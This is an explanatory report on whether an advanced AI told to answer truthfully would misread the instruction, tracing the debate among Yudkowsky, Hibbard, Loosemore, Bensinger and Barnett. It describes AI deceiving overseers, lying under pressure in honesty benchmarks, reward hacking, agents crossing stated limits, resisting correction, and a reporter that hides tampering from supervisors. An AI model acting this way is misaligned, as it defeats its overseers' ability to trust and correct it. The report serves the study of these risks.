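# Would an Advanced AI Told to Answer Truthfully Misread the Instruction and Cause a Catastrophe?

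## What the claim is and the terms it needs

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence systems could cause harm and how people can prevent it. One of the field's older disputes is whether a very capable system given an instruction as harmless-sounding as "Answer my questions truthfully" could cause a catastrophe, and whether it would have to misunderstand the instruction to do so. Writers on AI have long borrowed folktales in which a wish comes true to the letter and ruins the person who made it, using them to explain how a powerful system might do enormous damage while carrying out such a request.

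Critics think a catastrophic misreading is too unlikely to worry about. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to out-plan the people trying to stop it, which takes a much better grasp of language and human beings than understanding "answer truthfully" does. A system that misunderstood the instruction would therefore be too confused to out-plan anyone. Its confusion would also show up early, in ordinary use, while the system was still weak and its developers could correct it. The AI researcher Loosemore argues in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* that the doomsday stories come close to contradicting themselves, because they describe a machine that is intelligent enough to be unstoppable but holds views about human happiness that most people would take as a sign of insanity. Loosemore adds that real developers routinely put sanity checks into their systems.

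The reply is that a system could cause a catastrophe without misreading the instruction. It can understand exactly what a person meant and still pursue a different goal. It can also pursue exactly what the person asked for, by means the person would have ruled out had they thought of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays did much to start this debate, has complained that readers confuse this position with the claim that the system would misunderstand. In a May 2024 note at the top of his essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), he denies having expected a superintelligence (a system far more capable than any human) to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. His concern was what goals such a system would need to have.

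### From the words to the plan

An engineer who looks after an old bridge might tell an AI system to answer her questions truthfully. Four steps lead from her sentence to the system's behaviour: the words, the objective that developers built or trained into the system to stand for such words, the goal the system ends up with, and the plan it chooses. The *instruction* is only the words. The *objective* is the quantity or standard that developers use to train the system, or that the system uses to select its actions, and it may differ from the instruction.

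This report uses three terms for what can go wrong at any of these steps. A *bug* is a system's failure to do what its builders programmed or trained it to do. A *misreading* is a bug in which the system misunderstands the instruction. In a *design fault*, the system follows its objective, and the harm comes from the objective or from how hard the system pursues it.

The system might interpret "truthfully" as "bluntly" and become rude without becoming more accurate. This kind of misreading is a familiar problem. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* describes an old computer with a command called DWIM, for "Do What I Mean". After an error, the user typed DWIM and the machine tried to guess the intended command, with surprising success.

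The objective is harder to get right, because developers need something they can score. Suppose they subtract a point for every false statement. A system that answers "I don't know" to every question about the bridge gets a perfect score. It has understood the engineer and met its objective, but it is useless because of a harmless fault in the design. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) notes that a system that makes no statements satisfies even the strictest definition of truthfulness. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) describes a real case of the same kind of fault, in which designers built a system to win a boat-racing video game but rewarded it for in-game points. The system steered the boat in circles, collecting points indefinitely, and did not win the race.

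Even a well-chosen objective can leave a system with the wrong goal. If every bridge in the training data had accurate inspection records, "repeat the record" and "tell the truth" earn identical scores, and the system may learn to repeat the record. It will then confidently give false answers about a bridge whose records are outdated. Bales and colleagues report a laboratory example in which a system learned to collect apples in a virtual world and avoid monsters. It also learned to pick up shields, and it kept doing so in places that had no monsters, where shields were a waste of effort. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. By the definitions above, the bridge case is a bug, not a misreading, because the system understands the question but fails to give the true answers that the objective favours. The label "bug" fits a little awkwardly, since the training code ran correctly.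 Someone could reasonably blame the choice of training examples and call it a design fault.

The remaining possibility is a fault in the plan. The engineer asks how many bolts in the bridge have hidden cracks. The system controls maintenance robots, and the surest way to get a true answer is to pull out every bolt and look. It does so and reports the right number, but the bridge falls down. The system understood the question, and its objective was a true answer, which it gave. The collapse was a *side effect*, a change in the world that the goal neither includes nor penalizes. This is purely a design fault, and it is the case that people who say "nothing need be misread" mostly have in mind.

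*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* contains the best-known story of this type. Yudkowsky imagines an "Outcome Pump", a device that makes any outcome its user specifies more likely. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, so the user sets the device to favour futures in which she is far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body through the air. If the user forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each added condition rules out one harmful plan but leaves others possible, because people do not think to list plans they would never consider.

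A critic can fairly object that the pump does not understand English, or anything else, so the story is no guide to a machine that does. Yudkowsky grants that the story is not literally about an AI. Its lesson is about how much a person would have to put into a goal to make it safe, and that amount does not shrink merely because the machine could state the missing parts. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether it shrinks when developers can simply train a machine to act on what people mean.

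### Other ways to divide up failures

This report uses the labels bug, misreading and design fault to sort arguments, but many of the sources use different categories. Yudkowsky, for example, uses "technical failure" for code that runs as written but does not do what its programmer thinks it does. Loosemore quotes this passage from their dispute over an AI that fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. This report calls such a failure a design fault, although Yudkowsky's term suggests a breakdown.

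*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) sorts harms by what the system knows. In *misalignment*, the system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, for instance by giving confident answers that it knows are wrong but that human checkers cannot fault. *Mistakes* are harms the system does not foresee, as when an AI running a power grid overloads a line without knowing that the line needs maintenance. The fallen bridge could be either, depending on whether the system knew that its developers would object. An ordinary misreading is a mistake, and Shah and colleagues are close to the critics on mistakes because they expect standard safety engineering, including testing, to reduce the risk drastically. They do not express the same confidence about misalignment, which they treat as one of the two main problems for technical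 safety work.

A statistical division comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, who gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the tendency to go wrong in the same way each time, and variance is the scatter between attempts. Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. It is 0 for a model that always picks the same wrong option and 1 for a model whose errors are all inconsistent. On science questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires, models from 2025 became more incoherent the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues infer that future failures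 may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

This evidence counts against one picture of the danger, in which a machine relentlessly pursues the wrong thing. However, it does not separate misreadings from design faults, because a system that misreads "truthfully" in the same way every time shows pure bias, and so does a system with a badly chosen objective. The researchers think their results make research on badly specified goals relatively more important.

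### Goals, maximisers and oracles

A *final goal* is something a system pursues for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is something it pursues only because it helps with another goal, as a student might want money to buy textbooks. For an AI system, the usual example is more computing power. Part of the argument for extreme outcomes is that the same few instrumental goals help with many different final goals.

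How far a system takes its goal depends on how it chooses among plans. A *maximiser* always picks the plan with the highest expected score, however small the gain over the next best. For each plan $a$ it takes the probability of every outcome $o$, multiplies it by the score $U(o)$ of that outcome, adds up the results, and chooses the plan with the largest sum:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

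Let $U$ be 1 if the engineer gets a true answer about her bolts and 0 if she does not. Suppose that an ultrasound scan gives a 98% chance of a true answer and pulling out the bolts gives 99.9%. The maximiser pulls out the bolts, because $U$ does not include the bridge and losing it does not lower $U$. A system that needs only a high enough chance of a true answer might accept 98% and stop. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, similarly distinguishes tasks that a system can complete with a bounded amount of effort from goals that it can always fulfil a little further with more effort. A system built for bounded tasks can also ask its user what an ambiguous request means before it acts, which gives some protection against misreadings.

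An *oracle* is an AI system built only to answer questions. An instruction to be truthful seems to fit an oracle most naturally, and an oracle has no robots to take a bridge apart. Many systems that answer questions today can also browse the web and operate a computer, so they are not oracles.

The reply to the critics also needs a claim about intelligence. The philosopher Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so a highly intelligent system could have the sole aim of counting the grains of sand on a beach. If he is right, we can't assume that a system will care what the speaker meant just because it is intelligent.

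Bostrom adds that a very simple mind might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and that a mind that wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. His thesis is also only about what is possible, not about how easy it is to give a system a particular goal. Bales and colleagues review two objections. The philosophers Müller and Cannon hold that the kind of intelligence that could threaten humanity includes the ability to reflect on one's goals, and that a system with this ability would not keep just any goal it started with. Bales and colleagues are unpersuaded, because many intelligent people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without giving up their goals. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel's objection seems more damaging. He argues that safety depends on the goals that real systems will have, and that human intentions and training methods constrain those goals. An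 argument about all possible minds therefore does not settle what developers are likely to build.

### Truthfulness and honesty

The word "truthfully" covers both *truthfulness*, which is saying what is true, and *honesty*, which is saying what one believes. The two usually go together. But someone who sincerely warns that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck is honest and says something false. A man who thinks the last train leaves at ten and, out of spite, tells a stranger that it leaves at eleven is dishonest, even if the timetable has changed and the train does leave at eleven.

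Evans and colleagues give definitions for AI systems, each of which has to hold for every statement S:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

An honest system states S only if it believes S, so an honest system with no false beliefs is also truthful. One with false beliefs can still mislead people. Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness as a standard for AI, partly because an outsider can check a statement against the world without settling what it means for a machine to believe something. They also worry that if training rewards both honesty and some convenient falsehood, a system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood.

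The difficult part of defining honesty is belief. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that researchers can sometimes examine a model's internal workings and determine what it assesses to be true. In those cases, stating the opposite counts as dishonesty, while a false statement that the model assesses to be true counts as incompetence. When researchers can't determine what the model assesses to be true, they have no working definition of honesty.

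Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, avoid this problem by treating a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. They wrote about 1,500 test cases around checkable facts, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. In each, they put the model in a situation that rewarded a false statement, asked about the same fact neutrally several times, and compared the answers. Grok 2 contradicted its neutral answer in 63% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in about 27%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60).

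The prompts in these tests press the model to lie, so the figures do not measure how often a model would lie when simply asked for the truth. They do show that knowing the truth and stating it are different things, and that the models of early 2025 had made much more progress on knowing it. A developer who wants to turn "answer truthfully" into an objective has to decide which of the two to score.

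### How a language model gets its behaviour

Much of the early debate assumed that programmers would write a system's goal by hand. Loosemore describes the standard design as having explicit goal statements, machinery that breaks them into subgoals, and a function that assigns a number to every possible state of the world. The system tries to make that number as high as possible. He blames this design for the strange behaviour in the doomsday stories, and points out that nobody had ever built a generally intelligent machine that way. The same assumption underlies a text from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, which says that an AI system "is its source code" and acts only on instructions that people initiate.

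Present-day language models are built differently, in stages described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on advanced AI. In *pre-training*, a model processes billions or trillions of examples, largely from the internet. For text, the model predicts what comes next, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model has broad knowledge and continues text much as people would have written it, including common misconceptions.

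*Post-training* then shapes how the model behaves. Developers train it further on chosen examples and use *reinforcement learning*, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The rewards can be based on which answers people prefer, or on checks of whether mathematics or computer code is correct. Developers turn the model into an *agent* by connecting it to tools such as a web browser and a memory, and users give it goals in ordinary language.

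For the engineer at the bridge, this changes the order of the four steps. The objective shaped the model during training, and any goal the model may have formed then too. Her instruction comes last, when the model's dispositions already exist. Nobody typed "tell the truth" into the model as a goal, and nobody can learn what it pursues by reading its code. But the model gained a good understanding of ordinary English in pre-training, before developers began rewarding it for helpful answers. In the older picture, programmers had to fix the goal in code while the machine still understood nothing.

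The term "maximiser" also fits such a model less obviously than it fits the machine Loosemore describes. Hägele and colleagues point out that a language model does not optimise for anything before reinforcement learning. Developers have to train it to act like an optimiser, just as they have to train it to follow human intent, and it is unclear which kind of training will be more reliable in more capable systems.

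## Whether a system clever enough to be dangerous could misread a plain instruction

The dispute goes back to a proposal that the AI researcher Bill Hibbard published in 2001. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learned to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more intelligent machines as innate values, rewarding them for human happiness and punishing them for human unhappiness. In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that used the proposal as an example of technical failure. He imagined a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, that had learned to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones. If the network also counted a microscopic drawing of a smiley face as a smile, a superintelligence wired to pursue whatever the network counted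 as a smile might cover the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this story contradictory because the AI in it is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but can't tell a smiley from a human face. He wrote that even simple neural networks can learn the difference, and that face recognition systems were already picking out individuals in surveillance video. Hibbard argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, its hard-wired recognition of human expressions would be more accurate than a person's. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell have since made similar objections.

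### Telling two things apart and sorting them

Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell the two apart. In an email exchange that June, which Hibbard reproduced in his own replies, Yudkowsky pointed out that any computer can tell two pictures apart by comparing them bit by bit. He worried about which pictures the system would group with the smiles, because nothing in a picture determines that.

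Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, an essay of 2008, backs this up with a count. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are $N = 2^{65536}$ possible images. A rule for "smile" answers yes or no to each of them, which makes $2^N$ possible rules. Each new labelled example rules out half of the rules that are left. After $n$ different examples, the number of rules that still fit all the training data perfectly is

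$$\frac{2^N}{2^n} = 2^{N-n}$$

Since $N$ is vastly larger than any $n$ a developer could collect, the examples alone leave a vast number of possible rules. Networks still learn useful rules because their design favours some rules over others, a tendency called *inductive bias*. This bias may or may not favour the rule the user had in mind.

Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with a story that he could not trace and that may be untrue. US Army researchers took 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained a network on half of the photographs, and it classified the other half perfectly. In the Pentagon's tests, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise cloudy weather. The system that learned to repeat a bridge's inspection records failed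 in the same way.

Hibbard answered that people agree on most classifications and depend on that agreement to understand each other. An AI rewarded for classifying as people do would learn to do so, and people agree that a molecular smiley is not a human being. He accepted "classify in the same way humans do" as better wording than his own "recognize as accurately as any human". He had also replaced the hard-wiring, in a 2004 paper, with a system that would keep learning what people and their emotions look like.

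Dropping the hard-wiring changes the argument more than Hibbard or Yudkowsky seems to have recognized. In the 2001 design, engineers freeze what fairly simple machines have learned. However clever the later machine becomes, its intelligence never affects the part that gives rewards. It can distinguish a smiley from a face and still collect the reward, so the design doesn't contain the contradiction Hibbard complained of. In the 2004 design, the machine's growing knowledge of people feeds into the reward, which makes the smiley example much less convincing.

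Yudkowsky had another argument, which doesn't require the AI to misread anything. Suppose the AI has exactly Hibbard's concept of a smile. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people. Once it is powerful enough, it can wire human faces into permanent smiles and mass-produce them. He thought the 2004 version would fail in the same way, with the AI mass-producing things that resembled programmers expressing agreement. This would be a design fault, and it requires something close to a maximiser. The molecular smileys are the best-remembered image from the dispute, and they have probably done Yudkowsky's side some harm, because they make its case look like a claim that the AI would be stupid.

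### Loosemore's argument from fallibility

Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) turned Hibbard's complaint into a general argument. The title refers to a scenario the psychologist Gary Marcus described in the *New Yorker*, in which a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to pleasure.

Loosemore thinks all the doomsday machines share a design he calls Canonical Logical AI. Besides the explicit goals and numerical scores already described, such a machine has symbols that each stand for something identifiable in the world, and logical rules for combining them into statements. He contrasts this with a design he calls swarm relaxation, whose elements need not stand for anything on their own. They adjust to one another until, together, they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can, much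 as a reader makes out a smudged word from the visible letters, the sentence and the topic all at once. A swarm system's goals would be spread out in the same way, so no single badly worded goal could take over. Loosemore says no logical machine has achieved general intelligence, while about seven billion swarm systems, namely people, have. He concludes that nobody can say what logical machines would "inevitably" do.

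His next premise is that the doomsday stories rely on a "doctrine of logical infallibility". A machine that follows this doctrine can be uncertain, and may conclude that a plan has only an 80% chance of working. But once it has reached a conclusion, it cannot consider that its reasoning might be wrong, whatever evidence turns up.

Loosemore argues that a superintelligent machine would know its reasoning can fail. It would know that abstract symbols fit the world loosely, that its probabilities contain errors, and that it has to cut its searches short, so its conclusions may depend on where it stopped. He then imagines the programmers reminding the Nanny of this and telling it that a plan that conflicts with their intentions is a perfect example of such a failure. The story works only if the machine replies "I don't care." He finds it incredible that any coherent system, let alone an unstoppable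 one, could know so much about its own fallibility and still behave as if it were infallible.

He then predicts that a machine of the logical type would notice the contradiction in its own design and rebuild itself as a swarm system. It would put the code that checks its plans against its programmers' intentions in the most secure place it could, so even the worst-designed machine would end up safe.

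Loosemore objects to the assumption that a machine's goals could make it wildly incoherent on one subject, such as human happiness, while it stayed brilliant on every other, including how to stop people from switching it off. He argues that a machine that ignored overwhelming evidence about happiness would probably ignore evidence on other subjects too, throughout its development, and would never become superintelligent. He thinks anyone who believes the incoherence would stay confined to one subject has to show why. Readers often reduce his position to the claim that an AI too dumb to understand that it should be friendly is too dumb to be dangerous, but he has denied arguing this.

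### Knowing what someone meant and acting on it

The best-known reply predates the 2014 paper and answers an earlier essay by Loosemore on what he called "dumb superintelligence". Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky also works, summed up the reply in 2013 as "the genie knows, but doesn't care".

A superintelligence could understand an instruction and still cause a disaster, because it could have a different goal. Bensinger imagines someone who asks a superintelligence to fulfil their values and is surprised when disaster follows. The wisher had thought this impossible, since a superintelligence would be smart enough to understand the wish and powerful enough to grant it, and nobody built it to hate anyone. But great intelligence would give a machine an accurate picture of what people value without making those values its own goal.

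Bensinger argues that programmers may not be able to solve this problem by telling the machine to do what they mean. They start with a much simpler program, a "seed", which improves itself until it becomes a superintelligence. They have to write the instruction into the seed, before there is a superintelligence to ask for help, and the seed may not be able to understand the sentence "start understanding what I mean". By the time the machine understands what they should have written, it is already acting on the original instruction.

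The programmers might instead tell the seed AI to discard its values once it is clever enough to work out better ones. But then they have to write a test for "better" without fully understanding human values themselves, and if the test is slightly off, the machine will move towards the wrong values. The finished superintelligence could work out that its makers regret what they wrote and could rewrite itself to suit them, but it would have no reason to. Bensinger says that anyone who found code that made a machine care about its makers' real intentions would have solved the safety problem, but such code could be possible and still be hard to write.

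He also gives reasons to expect capable machines before safe ones. Far more people work on capability than on safety. Intelligence is useful for almost any goal, so even a project with slightly wrong goals has reason to increase it. And a machine can learn to be more intelligent from its own failures, because its predictions can be checked against what happens. It is much harder to check answers to ethical dilemmas this way.

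*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) quotes at length a passage from MIRI's research agenda that draws a parallel with humans. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sexual pleasure to serve reproduction do not conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent. They understand the process that made them but feel no pull to do what it "intended".

### What each argument takes for granted

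Loosemore treats a bad goal as if it were a bad inference. A machine that knows its reasoning is fallible has good reason to check whether the drip would produce pleasure and whether its dose calculations are right. But knowing this gives it no reason to doubt the goal of producing pleasure, because it did not reach that goal by reasoning.

In the bridge example, the engineer sees the robots pulling out bolts and shouts that she never wanted the bridge taken apart. If the system's score depends only on giving her a true answer, her protest changes what it believes about her but doesn't change the score of any plan. It can accept everything she says and keep pulling out bolts, without claiming to be infallible.

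Her protest does matter if the objective refers to what she wants. Suppose the system thinks there is a probability $p$ that she cares about the bridge. A scan scores 0.98 either way. Pulling out the bolts scores 0.999 if she doesn't care about the bridge, and −10 if she does. The expected score of pulling them out is

$$0.999\,(1-p) - 10\,p$$

which drops below 0.98 once $p$ passes about 0.0017. With these made-up numbers, a system that began with $p = 0.001$ would start on the bolts and stop as soon as she shouted. The system in the previous paragraph would carry on, and it might be just as intelligent. In Loosemore's scene, the programmers simply announce that a conflict with their intentions counts as an error. That is true for a machine whose goal is to carry out their intentions, and whether developers can build such a machine is the point in dispute.

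Loosemore shows that a machine could correct itself, but not that it would. A machine with the goal of maximising pleasure would count it as a loss to become a system that gives way to objections, because its plan would then fail. It might repair real faults in its reasoning but keep the goal, which would make it better at pursuing that goal.

Loosemore's argument about checking code is stronger. Yudkowsky had agreed that a program should compare its goals with what its programmers intended, but objected that a machine told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that must consult the programmers before acting would rewire their brains before consulting them. Scoring a machine on approval gives it a motive to tamper with the people who approve, which a rule to ask first does not. But the rule still has to define what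 counts as asking, because a machine could win a "yes" with a slanted description of its plan.

Bensinger's argument about the seed also assumes a particular design, in which programmers write the goals into a separate component before the machine understands much, and those goals then stay fixed while everything else improves. Loosemore's complaint about untried designs applies here too. In a system whose knowledge and motives develop together, it is less obvious that the machine could have a subtle understanding of people and still have a crude goal.

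The core of Bensinger's reply holds without that assumption, because people are Loosemore's own example of the swarm design. A confidence trickster understands what the victim wants but doesn't care about it. A system of either type could therefore know what people want without caring. Bensinger does not establish how likely this is. The phrase "doesn't care" sounds like a prediction, but the argument supports only "might not care". The likelihood depends on how developers build and train real systems, and nobody had much evidence about that in 2013.

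### What language models changed

Barnett argues that the evidence is now available. His main example is GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023. He separates three achievements that the debate tends to treat as one. A system can understand what people value. It can also state those values in a form that people can inspect and use, so that developers could ask it how good any given outcome is. And it can be motivated to bring good outcomes about. Barnett grants that MIRI's researchers never expected an advanced AI to fail at understanding and always thought motivation would be hard. But he says they also expected it to be very hard to get a usable statement of human values, a task they called value identification.

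Barnett argues that GPT-4 is well on the way to doing that task about as well as an ordinary person. When asked an ethical question, it usually gives a sensible answer that developers can see and use. It also tends to do what a user intended rather than what the words literally say. Barnett claims that part of the problem turned out to be easier than people had said, and that they should become somewhat more hopeful. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values or that safety is solved.

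Barnett cites Nate Soares of MIRI for the older view. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he described the scene in the film *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and called it a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett does not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at a task like filling a cauldron. He also reads Bensinger's phrase differently from many who repeat it. In his reading, the genie follows its orders, caring a great deal about the goal its programmers wrote and not at all about what they meant by it.

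In the discussion below Barnett's essay, Yudkowsky denied ever having expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people, as he did again in his 2024 note. He said he had held this view since 1996, and that it is harder and riskier to get something as complicated as human values into a system's motives than something simple. Barnett replied that he had explicitly said MIRI never doubted that a superintelligence would understand people, and that Yudkowsky was responding to someone else's argument.

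Yudkowsky and Barnett each have a point about the history. Yudkowsky was already separating recognition from reward in the 2006 emails, which makes it hard to believe that he invented the distinction after GPT-4 appeared. But *Magical Categories* also supports Barnett. In it Yudkowsky writes that novices take the problem to be one of coercing an AI, and that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", by which he means conveying the boundaries of concepts like "good" that no set of training examples can fully specify. Language models have brought a great deal of progress on communication. Barnett also quotes MIRI admitting that its researchers did not expect AI to reach GPT-4's command of language so early, before it could match people at general science.

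Whether this progress makes AI safer is a separate question. One participant in the discussion reduced Barnett's idea to one line of code that asks GPT what is good. Another replied that a line of code could also dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answered, which nobody thinks would solve anything. Defenders of the idea responded that a stranger on the telephone is slow and knows nothing of the situation, whereas a language model inside the system can follow its reasoning as it happens. That seems right, but the telephone comparison still shows that good advice has no effect on a system that isn't built to act on it.

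A more technical objection is that a system could understand human values very well and still learn to seek high ratings. When a system has a rich picture of the world, developers need less extra information to specify "what people value", but they also need less to specify every rival goal, such as "what people will rate highly". If training tends to settle on the simplest goal that explains the rewards, the result depends on which goal is simplest, and better understanding may not change that.

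People also disagree about what standard a statement of values has to meet. Answering everyday ethical questions as well as an ordinary person may not be enough if a far more powerful system is going to search for the outcome that the statement ranks highest, because the search will turn up cases that no ordinary person has ever had to judge. Barnett considers this standard unreasonable and inconsistent with the early essays. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky wrote of capturing the judgements that the wisher would make, and the wisher is an ordinary human. Barnett has the better reading of that essay, but we can't tell from its wording whether human-level judgement would be safe to maximise.

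The remaining question is whether the system would be motivated to follow the instruction. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, accepts that GPT-4 might predict human morality without caring about it, or might even be lying about its motives. He finds it more plausible that good behaviour in training carries over to new situations, as many other learned abilities do. Others have challenged sceptics to say what observation would show that a model only predicts what people want without preferring it itself. This is a fair demand, because a claim about hidden motives is worth little if no behaviour could count against it. But good behaviour by a system that has little to gain from misbehaving is weak evidence about stronger systems, and the argument from testing has the same problem.

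### Training on written principles

Bensinger argued that a sentence like "become friendly" means nothing to the seed program until someone codes it. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described constitutional AI, a way to train a language model on sentences of this kind. They wrote principles in ordinary English, had the model criticise its own answers against them and rewrite them, and trained it on the rewritten answers. A model then judged which of two answers fitted the principles better, and the researchers used those judgements as a source of reward.

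In this method, a model's understanding of English helps shape its behavior. The method is close to the checking code that Loosemore wanted, although developers set it up, not the model. It also weakens the argument about the order of events, because machines mastered language early enough for developers to use that mastery in training. Barnett suspects that MIRI's researchers expected machines to master language only just before they reached general intelligence, too late for it to help.

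A model trained by this method may understand the principles without being committed to them. Training reinforces whatever produces answers that the judging model approves of, which could be a sincere commitment to the principles or skill at sounding principled. If the judge rates confident false answers above hesitant true ones, the trained model will learn to sound confident, even when both models could correctly explain what "truthful" means.

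### What is left of the misreading claim in 2026

The critics have won the narrow point that a system able to outmanoeuvre the human race would know what "answer truthfully" means. Far weaker systems already do. Yudkowsky and Bensinger agree that a superintelligence would understand the instruction, so hardly anyone on either side now defends a catastrophe scenario that depends on its misunderstanding plain English.

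Smaller misreadings are still possible, and some could be serious, because intelligence does not supply missing facts. At the Battle of Balaclava in 1854, a British commander on high ground ordered his cavalry to stop the enemy from carrying away captured guns. The officers in the valley could not see those guns, and the Light Brigade charged a different battery, with terrible losses. An AI system that controls a chemical plant could make a similar mistake if an operator told it to open "the east valve" and the plant had two. The critics' argument gives little reassurance here, because it assumes that a dangerous system has to out-plan the people trying to stop it, and a system that already controls the valves does not. The harm depends on how much people have put under the system's control and whether it asks when it is unsure.

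In other cases the speaker has not settled what the words mean. Yudkowsky gives the example of Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support became the subject of a long public dispute. A machine could not learn from pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece whether ending her life support would be murder, because the question did not arise there. "Truthfully" has borderline cases as well. Suppose the engineer asks whether her bridge is safe, and the system estimates a one-in-20,000 chance of collapse this year. "Yes" might be truthful or misleading, and she may never have thought about how low the risk must be for "yes" to be truthful. A more intelligent system would see the ambiguity more clearly, but it would still have to ask her or choose for her.

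None of this gives much support to the fear that a superintelligence would destroy the world by misunderstanding an instruction. The remaining risk of catastrophe is from systems that understand an instruction but do something else, because training rewarded something else or because the instruction left out an important limit. This happened on a small scale in 2025 and 2026, when some AI agents wrote in their reasoning that a limit applied and then crossed it.

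## What a system learns when it is trained to give true answers

Developers cannot reward an answer simply for being true. Outside areas such as mathematics and computer code, they have to rely on human or AI judges. The system is therefore trained to give answers that the judges mark as true, which differs from answering truthfully wherever the judges are mistaken.

Astral Codex Ten's blog post *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) illustrates this with superstitions. A trainer asks an AI what happens when you break a mirror, then marks "seven years of bad luck" wrong and "nothing, that's just superstition" right. These examples also fit unintended rules such as "call everything a superstition". The trainer can rule that one out by adding a real danger, such as sticking a fork in an electrical socket. But adding examples can't rule out "say what the trainer believes", because the trainer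 marks answers according to those beliefs. If the trainer marks even one answer wrongly, this rule fits the examples better than telling the truth does.

### The vault and the photograph

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), studied this problem with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system runs the vault's defences by searching through sequences of actions, many of them too complicated for a person to follow. A component called the *predictor* works out what the vault's camera would show after each sequence, and the system carries out the one whose predicted video people would like best.

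A video may show a diamond in place because the diamond is safe or because someone has taped a photograph of it over the lens. To predict that the camera will go on showing a diamond after a theft, the predictor has to take the photograph into account, so its internal workings must in some sense represent the tampering. To get at this information, developers could add a second component, the *reporter*, which uses those internal workings to answer questions in English. They would train it on simple scenes in which people can be sure what happened.

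Two different kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A *direct translator* finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into words. A *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would conclude and gives that as its answer. Here is how each would answer "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Answer a viewer marks as right |
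|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tapes a photograph over the lens | Diamond | No | Yes | Yes |

If the training scenes include only safe diamonds and obvious thefts, the two reporters get identical scores, and nobody can tell from the scores which one training produced. If the training scenes also include, by mistake, some with photographs that fool the people labelling them, the human simulator scores higher.

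A reporter that acted as a human simulator would be useless as a safeguard. The system would search for actions that lead to a good video and a reassuring answer, and the photograph provides both. In the story, the loss is one diamond. But the vault stands for any powerful system whose supervisors see only what their sensors show them, and in such a system the same failure could hide a catastrophe until it was too late to stop. The reporter would fail to warn of the catastrophe rather than cause it.

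These failures don't involve a misreading, because Christiano and colleagues count a case as a failure only if the model understands the question and knowingly gives a plainly wrong answer. When the labels contain mistakes, the human simulator is a design fault, because it does exactly what the objective rewards. When the labels are perfect and training still produces a human simulator, the failure is closer to a bug. It is goal misgeneralisation, as with the system that learned to repeat a bridge's inspection records.

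### Why more labels do not settle it

Collecting a million more simple scenes would not help developers tell the two reporters apart, because both would label every scene correctly. Developers would need correctly labeled scenes that would fool a viewer.

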